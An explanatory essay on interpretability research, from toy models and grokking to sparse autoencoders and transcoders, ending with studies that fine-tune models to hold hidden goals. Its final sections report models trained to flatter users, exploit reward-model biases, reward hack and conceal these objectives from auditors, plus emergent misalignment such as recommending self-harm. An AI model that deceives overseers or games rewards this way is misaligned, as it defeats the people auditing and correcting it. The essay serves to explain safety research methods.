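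Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger examples. They gave one network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In other small networks, they found features arranged as triangles and tetrahedra, and sudden jumps in performance during training that reminded them of energy levels in physics.

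Most of the skill in this study lies in choosing a model simple enough for its geometry to be visible. The researchers had to train many networks, so they needed to know how to make training work. But each run was tiny, so experience of keeping hundreds of processors running would have made no difference. They supply a notebook that readers can use to reproduce the five-feature figure.

Researchers have developed this work in two main directions, one practical and one theoretical. The best-known practical response is sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the overlapping features. Theoretical work also continues, and training choices have become more prominent in it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the toy model to 1,000 features, connects superposition to the way models improve with size, and identifies weight decay as a good tool for changing how much superposition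 a network uses. Knowing optimisation well would be an advantage in that line of research, even though the networks are still small.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those training pairs right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

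The network works like a clock face. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads off the result. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine these using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

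For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score very close to 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

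The work that led to this explanation began when Tom Lieberum, a co-author, built a minimal version of the task and noticed that the network's activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed. Nanda then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the network's weights. The weights of the embedding matrix had looked unreadable in their original coordinates, but after the transform only six frequencies stood out, and later parts of the network used five of them. Nanda and Smith's advice to newcomers about choosing a basis applies directly here because changing coordinates made the algorithm visible.

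The researchers tested the explanation by editing the network. According to the theory, the output depends on ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they removed those ten directions, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. When they removed everything except the ten directions, the loss fell by half, because the rest of the activation had been contributing noise. They also repeated the analysis on four networks with different random starting parameters and found the same algorithm with different frequencies.

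Because they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five final frequencies, and how much worse those versions did on the training examples with the five frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the ordinary loss curves were flat, but the network relied more and more on the trigonometric circuit. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

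### Why the addition result depended on training choices

Nanda and colleagues suggest an explanation for weight decay's role. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the trigonometric method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay penalises large weights, so with enough examples it eventually favours the trigonometric method.

Their experiments fit this account. Without weight decay or a substitute, the network never generalised. It generalised at once when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, but when trained on 20% or less, it hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. In arithmetic modulo 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorise, the researchers had to increase the weight decay from 1 to 5.

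The choice of regularisation also affected how easy the network was to interpret. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could also lead to grokking, but the embeddings of networks trained with it weren't concentrated on a few frequencies. A researcher who had chosen dropout might have missed the clue that made the original network so easy to understand. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights prevented grokking.

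Some of the networks also became unstable in bursts during training. Nanda and colleagues could cause these bursts deliberately by calculating the loss less precisely, which rounded many small gradients to zero. An experienced training engineer would probably have diagnosed this faster than most interpretability researchers. So optimisation knowledge transfers to this work, but a person can acquire it by training hundreds of tiny networks that each take little compute.

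Researchers have since explained grokking in more depth. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues described it in 2023 as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. They predicted two new effects from this theory and then observed both. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising, and in semi-grokking, the late improvement is only partial. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks other than transformers also grokked.

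Researchers originally hoped to use such measurements to anticipate sudden changes in large models, but this has proved harder. They usually have to understand the finished network before they know what to measure in its earlier versions. Nanda and colleagues said they couldn't predict when a jump would happen, and that their measures applied only to small networks doing this one task. The survey still treats grokking as the setting where the approach has worked most completely.

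### Whether toy results carry over

One objection is that researchers chose these networks because they were easy to understand. The models in the 2021 study had no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The toy models of superposition learn from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The addition network has one task and one circuit, whereas a language model has a huge number of both. If the results don't carry over to large models, studying those models may require different skills.

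Nanda's reply relies mainly on induction heads. In 2023 he said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the question was empirical and that there was little data so far. He said that induction heads, which he and his colleagues had discovered in two-layer models, also appeared in every transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview from the same year, he said he had also found them himself in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. He called this one of the best vindications of studying tiny models.

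Induction heads are a strong example of a small-model finding that carries over to large models, but they are only one example, and the most favourable. Their presence in a large model doesn't show that they contribute as much to its performance as they do in a small one. The model with 3 billion parameters could still do part of its task without them, which suggests that it had other methods. The case for modular addition is much weaker, because nothing in the original study showed that larger models add in the same way.

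Nanda also thinks the objection fairly applies to some researchers. He told The Inside View that people often make the crucial mistake of writing detailed proposals about toy models without any plan to check the results in a real language model. On this view, a toy model is a source of hypotheses to test in a larger model. Researchers need access to the larger model and the ability to examine it, but somebody else can train it. Companies such as Hugging Face publish their models, so a researcher with one GPU can switch off attention heads in a model that took hundreds of GPUs to train.

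### Who did the engineering

The contribution statements give some evidence about individual skills. The addition study had five authors. Three, including Nanda, were independent researchers, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda did most of the research, and the networks were small enough that the team could publish the analysis as an online notebook. There is no sign of distributed engineering. But Nanda thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had worked before, and said the investigation would never have happened without the mentoring he received there. He evidently needed research guidance that a list of prerequisites wouldn't have given him, rather than practice on large training runs.

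Anthropic's two papers on attention heads are less clear-cut. In the 2021 study, Nelson Elhage created the toy models, and Olah and Nanda analysed them. According to the contribution statement, experiments on large models had also informed the theory, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped to build the distributed training system behind those models. Elhage worked on that system too, and he was the main author of Garcon, a tool the team called crucial, which reads the activations of models of any size. Elhage used both sets of skills, though the statement doesn't show whether either made him better at the other.

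The 2022 study of in-context learning needed the most engineering. Its author list identifies three people as core research contributors and four others as core infrastructure contributors. The study required training dozens of models, the largest of them substantial by 2022 standards, and saving snapshots during training. The team needed distributed engineering, even if the people who interpreted the heads didn't have to supply it.

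All four studies required knowledge of linear algebra and model architecture. Optimisation knowledge mattered whenever the researchers trained their own networks, especially in the work on grokking. Benchmark discipline and metric-driven judgement mattered less. The researchers invented numerical measures, such as the gap between early and late loss, but used them to test explanations, not as scores to improve. They compared their results with random matrices, repeated random tokens and edited networks much more often than with rival methods.

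But these papers are a narrow sample. Nanda and Olah each co-wrote three of them, and three came from Anthropic. They are also celebrated successes on problems that suited small networks. They show that excellent interpretability research is possible without much large-scale training experience, but not how often small projects fail or whether the same researchers would have done better work if they had known more about training.

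## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing on large models

Interpretability researchers began to need large-scale training when they tried to undo superposition in real language models. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has to be trained before it can be used. An SAE for a large model can have billions of parameters and learn from more data than a single machine can hold.

### How researchers train an SAE

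Let x be a vector of activations from a language model. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline at OpenAI, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x′ = W₂z + b.

Each entry of z gives the strength of one latent, an entry in the SAE's learned dictionary. The matching column of W₂ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x′, and b and c are constants that the network learns. There are usually many more latents than entries in x, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises

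‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. If λ is too small, hundreds of latents are active and the result is hard to read. If λ is too large, the SAE loses information about x.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active latent. If a single latent should have strength v and its direction has length one, training minimises (v − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = v − λ/2. Halving all the strengths and doubling the length of every column of W₂ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually keep the columns at length one.

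Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used a different rule called JumpReLU. Each latent has its own threshold, below which the SAE sets it to zero, and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. But a tiny change in a threshold rarely changes that number, so the penalty has no useful gradient. The researchers had to approximate one and tune the width of the approximation. The thresholds didn't train at all when the width was too narrow, and the reconstruction got worse when it was too wide.

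### Dead latents and learning rates

A latent that is inactive on an input usually gets no training signal from it. If a latent stops activating altogether, it may never recover, and the compute spent on it is wasted. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of their SAEs died. They also note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an SAE Anthropic trained in 2024.

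They found two remedies. One was to start training with W₁ equal to the transpose of W₂, so that each latent initially reads and writes the same direction. The other was a second loss. Let e = x − x′ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and let e′ be an attempt to reconstruct e from a few hundred dead latents. Training then minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖e − e′‖²,

where α is typically 1/32. The dead latents now have a gradient and can become useful again. The extra loss added about 10% to the cost of training. In the team's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and learned from GPT-4's activations, only 7% of latents were dead.

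Anyone who had trained large language models would have recognised much of this work. On its GPT-4 runs, the team had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable. The extra loss rarely produced an invalid number, and the team set it to zero when it did. The team also tested learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to large ones. The highest rate that worked was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. Going from 32,768 latents to 16 million, about 500 times as many, therefore means dividing the learning rate by about 22. The number of tokens needed for full training on GPT-4 grew as n to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. The team trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens but didn't have enough compute to finish.

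Gao and colleagues' work on SAEs is the clearest evidence so far against the claim that training experience adds almost nothing. They say their largest SAEs wouldn't have been feasible without their engineering improvements. They split the 16 million latents into 512 parts and wrote GPU code that skips most of the multiplications by zero. A simple implementation could have been ten times slower. Some standard methods for training language models didn't help, however. For example, engineers often spread a model's layers across machines, but an SAE has too few layers for that.

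Judging an SAE by its reconstruction error was less successful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, without explaining anything.

Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-4 became at predicting text. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale whose baseline is setting all the activations to zero, but this damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions. They found it would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate depends on knowing how loss falls as training compute rises, so knowledge of training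 helped them judge their own SAE more strictly.

Working out what a latent responds to takes other skills. Gao and colleagues describe a latent from earlier work that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responded to every "stop" scored high because the scoring method mostly rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the latent was active. Catching the error requires checking cases where the explanation predicts activity but the latent is inactive. These checks are more important for larger SAEs because their latents tend to be more specific.

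### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Researchers shuffle activations before training an SAE on them, because the SAE can otherwise learn false patterns from their original order. For its 2023 study, Anthropic had to shuffle 100 billion activations of about 1 KB each, or 100 TB. Under its old method, each job read all of the data and wrote out one share of it. With shares of 100 GB, 1,000 jobs would each have read 100 TB, for a total of 100 petabytes (PB).

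The new method shuffles the data in passes. In Anthropic's example, a job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes its output to 100 files. On the first pass, each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it, and divides it among its 100 files. The jobs' first files together contain the first hundredth of the final order, their second files contain the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but the engineers now have 100 separate shuffles of 1 TB instead of one of 100 TB. A second pass splits these into 10,000 shuffles of 10 GB. Those fit in memory, so a third pass completes the shuffle, and the three passes read 300 TB in total.

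One pass can shuffle up to 100 GB, and each additional pass multiplies that limit by 100, so two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB.

This is distributed engineering, but someone who knew enough about optimisation to judge how much randomness training needs might have avoided some of it. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations only within groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't have helped much, though they didn't test this systematically. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Circuit Tracing* that skipping the shuffle made results significantly worse, but they suspected that a partial shuffle would do as well as a full one.

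### Finding examples for millions of latents

After training an SAE, researchers need to see what each latent responds to. Anthropic shows them passages from a 100-million-token dataset that activate the latent to different degrees. A single job could collect these passages for a small dictionary, but not for millions of latents.

Anthropic's engineers split both the tokens and the latents into slices. Each job takes one slice of tokens and one of latents. For every latent in its slice, it records the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, plus ten times as many chosen at random from those that activate it. A second set of jobs merges these records to find each latent's strongest examples in the whole dataset.

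The researchers also want to know how strongly the latent activates on the words around each example. At first, each job loaded the activations for the examples of one group of latents, which was slow because the examples were scattered across the dataset. The engineers added a pass in which each job goes through one slice of the dataset and copies the activations for each group's examples into a separate file. The next jobs can then read only the activations they need.

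None of these steps involves training, so a good database engineer could build the pipeline. It produces a web page for each latent, and somebody still has to look at the examples and decide what they have in common.

### Gemma Scope

Most early work on large models used SAEs at a single layer, often in a model that outsiders couldn't examine. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of two of Google's open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and on selected layers of a third with 27 billion. At each layer they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Their main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each with between 16,000 and a million latents and trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 15% of the 9-billion-parameter model's, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

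Storage was a larger problem than usual in language-model training. A language model takes in each token as one integer, but an SAE takes in the thousands of numbers the model computed for it. The activations from one location in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TB, and the whole project stored about 20 PB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as recomputing them, so they saved them all and could retrain SAEs at any time.

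An SAE also gets through its data very quickly because it is so shallow. Training one at full speed required reading more than a gigabyte per second from disk. The team often trained several on the same activations, so it built servers that read the data once and passed it to all of them. If one training job crashed or ran slowly, the servers could supply the batches it had missed. People who have kept large training runs supplied with data would be well prepared for this work, even though the volumes and access patterns differ.

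The team could reuse much of this work for the second release. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall did most of the project, starting from code that Lieberum and Varma had mainly designed for the first release. So one person can lead a very large training project if colleagues have already solved the hardest engineering problems.

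McDougall and colleagues also say they are now less excited about research into new SAE architectures and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour. They also ask how SAEs compare with simple baselines, which was still in dispute. If other researchers share these priorities, optimisation knowledge will matter less for using SAEs than it did for inventing them.

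### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but it doesn't explain how the next layer uses them. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it describes a step of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed how to trace circuits with transcoders in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), using models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

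Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to whole models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If aₘ is the vector of latents at layer m, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

yℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ.

The design needs a matrix for each pair of layers. For one of the two models studied, a research model with 17 MLP layers, that means 153 matrices instead of the 17 that separate transcoders would need. The largest transcoder for this model had 10 million latents and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for the other model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents and was trained on about 16 billion.

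Training a transcoder with 5 million latents for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take an estimated 3,844 hours on an H100, a leading GPU of the time. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but only about one-seventieth of the GPU time Hugging Face used for SmolLM3's main run.

The main engineering difficulty is communication, because the latents are spread over many processors that must combine their partial predictions for every layer after each batch. For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder therefore sends L times as much data over the network as before, although each processor does the same amount of arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues call this difference non-obvious and advise other teams to spend more time measuring and improving network performance. An engineer who has worked on tensor parallelism would probably check the network first.

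At Google, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models. They saved work by using a variant of the code that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had written for skipping zeros. To shorten training, they started from the latents of single-layer models they had already trained. When they simply joined those dictionaries together, many latents at different layers represented much the same concept. They fixed this by choosing latents from the earliest layer upwards and, after each choice, ruling out the most similar latent in each later layer. Choosing good starting values is a standard part of optimisation, but they noticed this problem only when they considered what the latents represented.

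### From a graph to an explanation

With a trained transcoder, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how active latents affect one another and the model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back its errors, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of latent s on latent t then becomes a simple product,

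effect = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is a weight that combines all the direct routes from s to t. The effects arriving at t add up to its value before the threshold.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least important nodes and connections, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. A person then has to interpret the remaining graph, which may still have hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections.

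One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Three latents responded to "Digital", each in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word's first letter, so the researchers treated the three as a group. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. They sometimes began with automatic labels for individual latents, but human labels were generally more reliable.

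To test an explanation, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations in a group of latents and checked whether the rest of the model changed as the graph predicted. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one route that found the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers still found good evidence for separate routes, though they warned against reading much into the particular numbers.

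Anthropic's researchers were also willing to give up an explanation when the evidence contradicted it. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead when it writes rhyming poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", they expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, they found latents for "rabbit" active before the second line began. When they suppressed those latents, Claude ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended the line with "green".

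Training skill made these experiments possible, because the researchers couldn't have seen those latents in such detail with any earlier tool. But they still had to decide for themselves which prompts to try and what would count against their guess. Anthropic said that it took a person a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. The team's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. A laboratory can reuse a trained transcoder, but somebody has to spend those hours on every new prompt.

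The method also has gaps that a larger training run wouldn't fill. The researchers fix the attention weights, so a graph can show what a head moved from one word to another but not why it attended there. In terms from the 2021 work on transformer circuits, the graph includes the output-value matrix but leaves out the query-key matrix, so anyone using it to study induction heads would miss half of the mechanism.

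### When good training gives the wrong circuit

A transcoder can also reproduce a model's behaviour without using the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known.

A cross-layer transcoder can make two steps of a model's computation appear as one in the attribution graph. Suppose the model's first layer checks whether A and B are both present, and its second layer checks whether that result and C are both present. A faithful transcoder has one latent for each check, so both are active when A, B and C are all present. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use one latent for "A, B and C", which reads from the first layer and writes the correct results to both layers, and another for "A and B but not C", which writes only to the first. A sparsity penalty favours this version because it produces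 the same outputs with never more than one active latent.

A training engineer watching the loss would not notice the flaw, because the unfaithful version has the lower loss. Researchers found it in a small model with a known answer, the kind of study described in the previous section. The same work reports preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models too. It is still unclear how often this affects published explanations.

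### Using other people's dictionaries

Most researchers don't need to train any of this themselves. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page gives a few lines of Python that load an SAE. *circuit-tracer*, an open library, builds attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change latents to test an explanation. It only works if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have published replications and extensions of the original work.

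Later studies show that the substitution works. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Google's second release to examine how further training changes a model. Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted outside researchers to use the release to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents.

SAEs are also available for more models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for seven models in the Qwen family, including some that send each token through only part of the network. But a release may not fit a researcher's question. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that *Qwen-Scope* mainly covers models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, and only their residual streams. Studying instruction-following versions, along with attention and MLP outputs, therefore required training new SAEs.

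People who download an SAE inherit the decisions made in training it. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma releases and a similar one for Llama leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* instead leaves out unusually large activations, without specifying the exact cut-off. A user who doesn't know this may feed the SAE activations unlike any it was trained on and mistake the result for a discovery. In the same tests, the SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to account for 32% to 42% of the variation in its activations. Users can notice such problems without knowing how to train an SAE, but they need to find out how the one they are using was trained.

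Researchers who need a new dictionary can often train one on modest hardware. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, SAEs that learn from several sets of activations at once, to compare snapshots of language models from different points in training. Each crosscoder took 6 to 12 hours to train on a single GPU, and the authors saw no need to split the work across machines. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for cross-layer transcoders, includes recommended settings for two small models. Training a transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took less than 18 hours on eight GPUs, about half as long as one of Hugging Face's training ablations.

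| Work | Model studied | Latents | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | Dictionary split into 512 parts |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Three Gemma 2 models | 16,000 to 1 million in each of 400+ SAEs | 4–16 billion per SAE | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
| Ameisen and colleagues (estimate) | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 H100 hours |
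| *CLT-Forge* | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 65,536 (dictionary size) | 307 million | About 141 H100 hours |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Snapshots from pretraining | 16,384 | About 400 million | 6–12 hours on one A100 |

These tools handle most of the distributed engineering in small projects, but less of the optimisation. *CLT-Forge* recommends a sparsity penalty six times as large for the Llama model as for GPT-2. During the GPT-2 run, dead latents increased as the penalty rose, while reconstruction quality peaked early and then declined. Someone training a transcoder for a third model has to recognise these patterns and decide which compromise to accept. They could learn to do that from a few overnight runs, without having trained a large language model.

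Researchers may also need fewer trained dictionaries than they thought. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", meaning they largely correspond to neurons the model already had. Ameisen and colleagues had expected that graphs made from ordinary neurons would yield plenty of insights. If so, some researchers could study the model's neurons directly, without training a transcoder.

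Open tools cannot supply activations from a model that its owner keeps private. Lieberum and colleagues said they worked on open models partly because outsiders had found it hard to build on SAEs trained for proprietary ones. Anyone who wants a new SAE for an unreleased frontier model has to work with the company that owns it, and the company needs engineers who can train one at that scale.

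## Studies that train or fine-tune language models in order to interpret them

An SAE is a separate network, so training one leaves the language model unchanged. In much of the interpretability research of 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained the language model itself. They gave it a hidden goal for colleagues to find, taught it to describe activations in words, or trained it from scratch so that its circuits would be easier to read. This work requires knowing how to train a language model, so the relevant question is how much training experience a person needs, and of what kind.

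Most of it is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a fairly small set of new examples. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the correction has rank 64, B and A together contain about 1 million numbers, compared with 67 million in W. The optimiser only has to track the 1 million. LoRA spares researchers from managing hundreds of GPUs, but it doesn't always fit on one. A model with 70 billion parameters still takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 holds 80 GB.

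### Giving a model something to hide

Researchers test methods for finding hidden goals on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden goal, because nobody knows whether an ordinary model has one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

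The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learned to imitate 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, it learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour in tests. The documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it. When the researchers then told the model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

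Hu, Wright and colleagues saw a similar effect in preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to get a high score without doing what was intended. Depending on the documents, the models then reward hacked more often or less often. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on documents often, but not always, gives models what appear to be genuine beliefs, so researchers have to check each model organism before relying on it.

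Sheshadri and colleagues did a modest amount of training, with one pass through the data in batches of eight, or 750 updates for the conversations and 5,000 for the documents. They put more work into stopping the models from confessing. They collected prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the responses to remove them, and trained a second LoRA correction on the results. One version of the model learned only to imitate the rewritten responses. The other also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made it better at keeping its secret.

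These training choices strongly affected how useful interpretability tools appeared. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools. It identified 51.3% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and then been trained to imitate the rewritten responses, but only 22.2% in models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. In the first group, five tools that use the model's activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models penalised for confessing, the same tools lowered it by more than three percentage points on average.

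A researcher who tested the tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that they worked. Sheshadri and colleagues also point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations, which may make models trained this way unrealistically easy to investigate. People with fine-tuning experience are better placed to anticipate this problem and build harder tests, even without experience of large training runs.

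### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), a later Anthropic study by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues that reused the model, describes how it was made. Anthropic first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a corpus that included documents about an invented Oxford University paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

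In the second stage, Anthropic used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. The other five appeared only in the documents. Only a model with a general goal of pleasing reward models would have a reason to act on those five, so researchers can use them to distinguish that goal from 47 separate habits.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective found it. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes a model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as somebody else. Marks and colleagues also had the model continue plain text without chat formatting. Neither technique requires looking at activations.

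SAEs can also help with this kind of audit, but a later experiment raises doubts about how. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents in earlier work found the objective using an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, and failed using one trained without the invented documents. The first SAE may have served mainly as a way to search the training data. To notice this, a researcher has to ask what data went into each network, as people who train models normally do.

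### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used three datasets known to cause it: risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. When asked unrelated questions, models trained on such data have sometimes recommended self-harm or expressed a desire to take over the world.

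Interpretability researchers want to know what changes inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used SAEs to look for features linked to the behaviour, and gave their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*. A simpler approach is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other:

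d = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

Researchers can then use d as a steering vector and see what the model writes. Minder and colleagues used about 100 trial outputs to choose the steering strength, and the method worked best when the model was close to incoherent.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to interpret such activation differences in six models, two for each dataset. To make the task more realistic, they filled half the training data with ordinary chat. Five of the six models then showed no emergent misalignment, although all six had still learned the narrow behaviour. The differences generally revealed the subject of the training data, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model.

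A direction that reveals what a model has learned may not be the one that makes it misbehave. To show that it is, researchers would have to remove it and check that the model stops misbehaving on unrelated questions but keeps its other abilities. They would also have to control the mixture of training data, because adding ordinary chat can remove the effect they want to explain. Removal tests of this kind are familiar from circuit research, and controlling the data mixture is familiar from model training.

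### Models that describe activations

In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations. For example, they might tell a chatbot to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train a second model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations alone. They know the right answer because they wrote the instruction.

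Karvonen and colleagues trained more general versions, which they call activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. They trained it to answer questions about instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much training data from it as they want.

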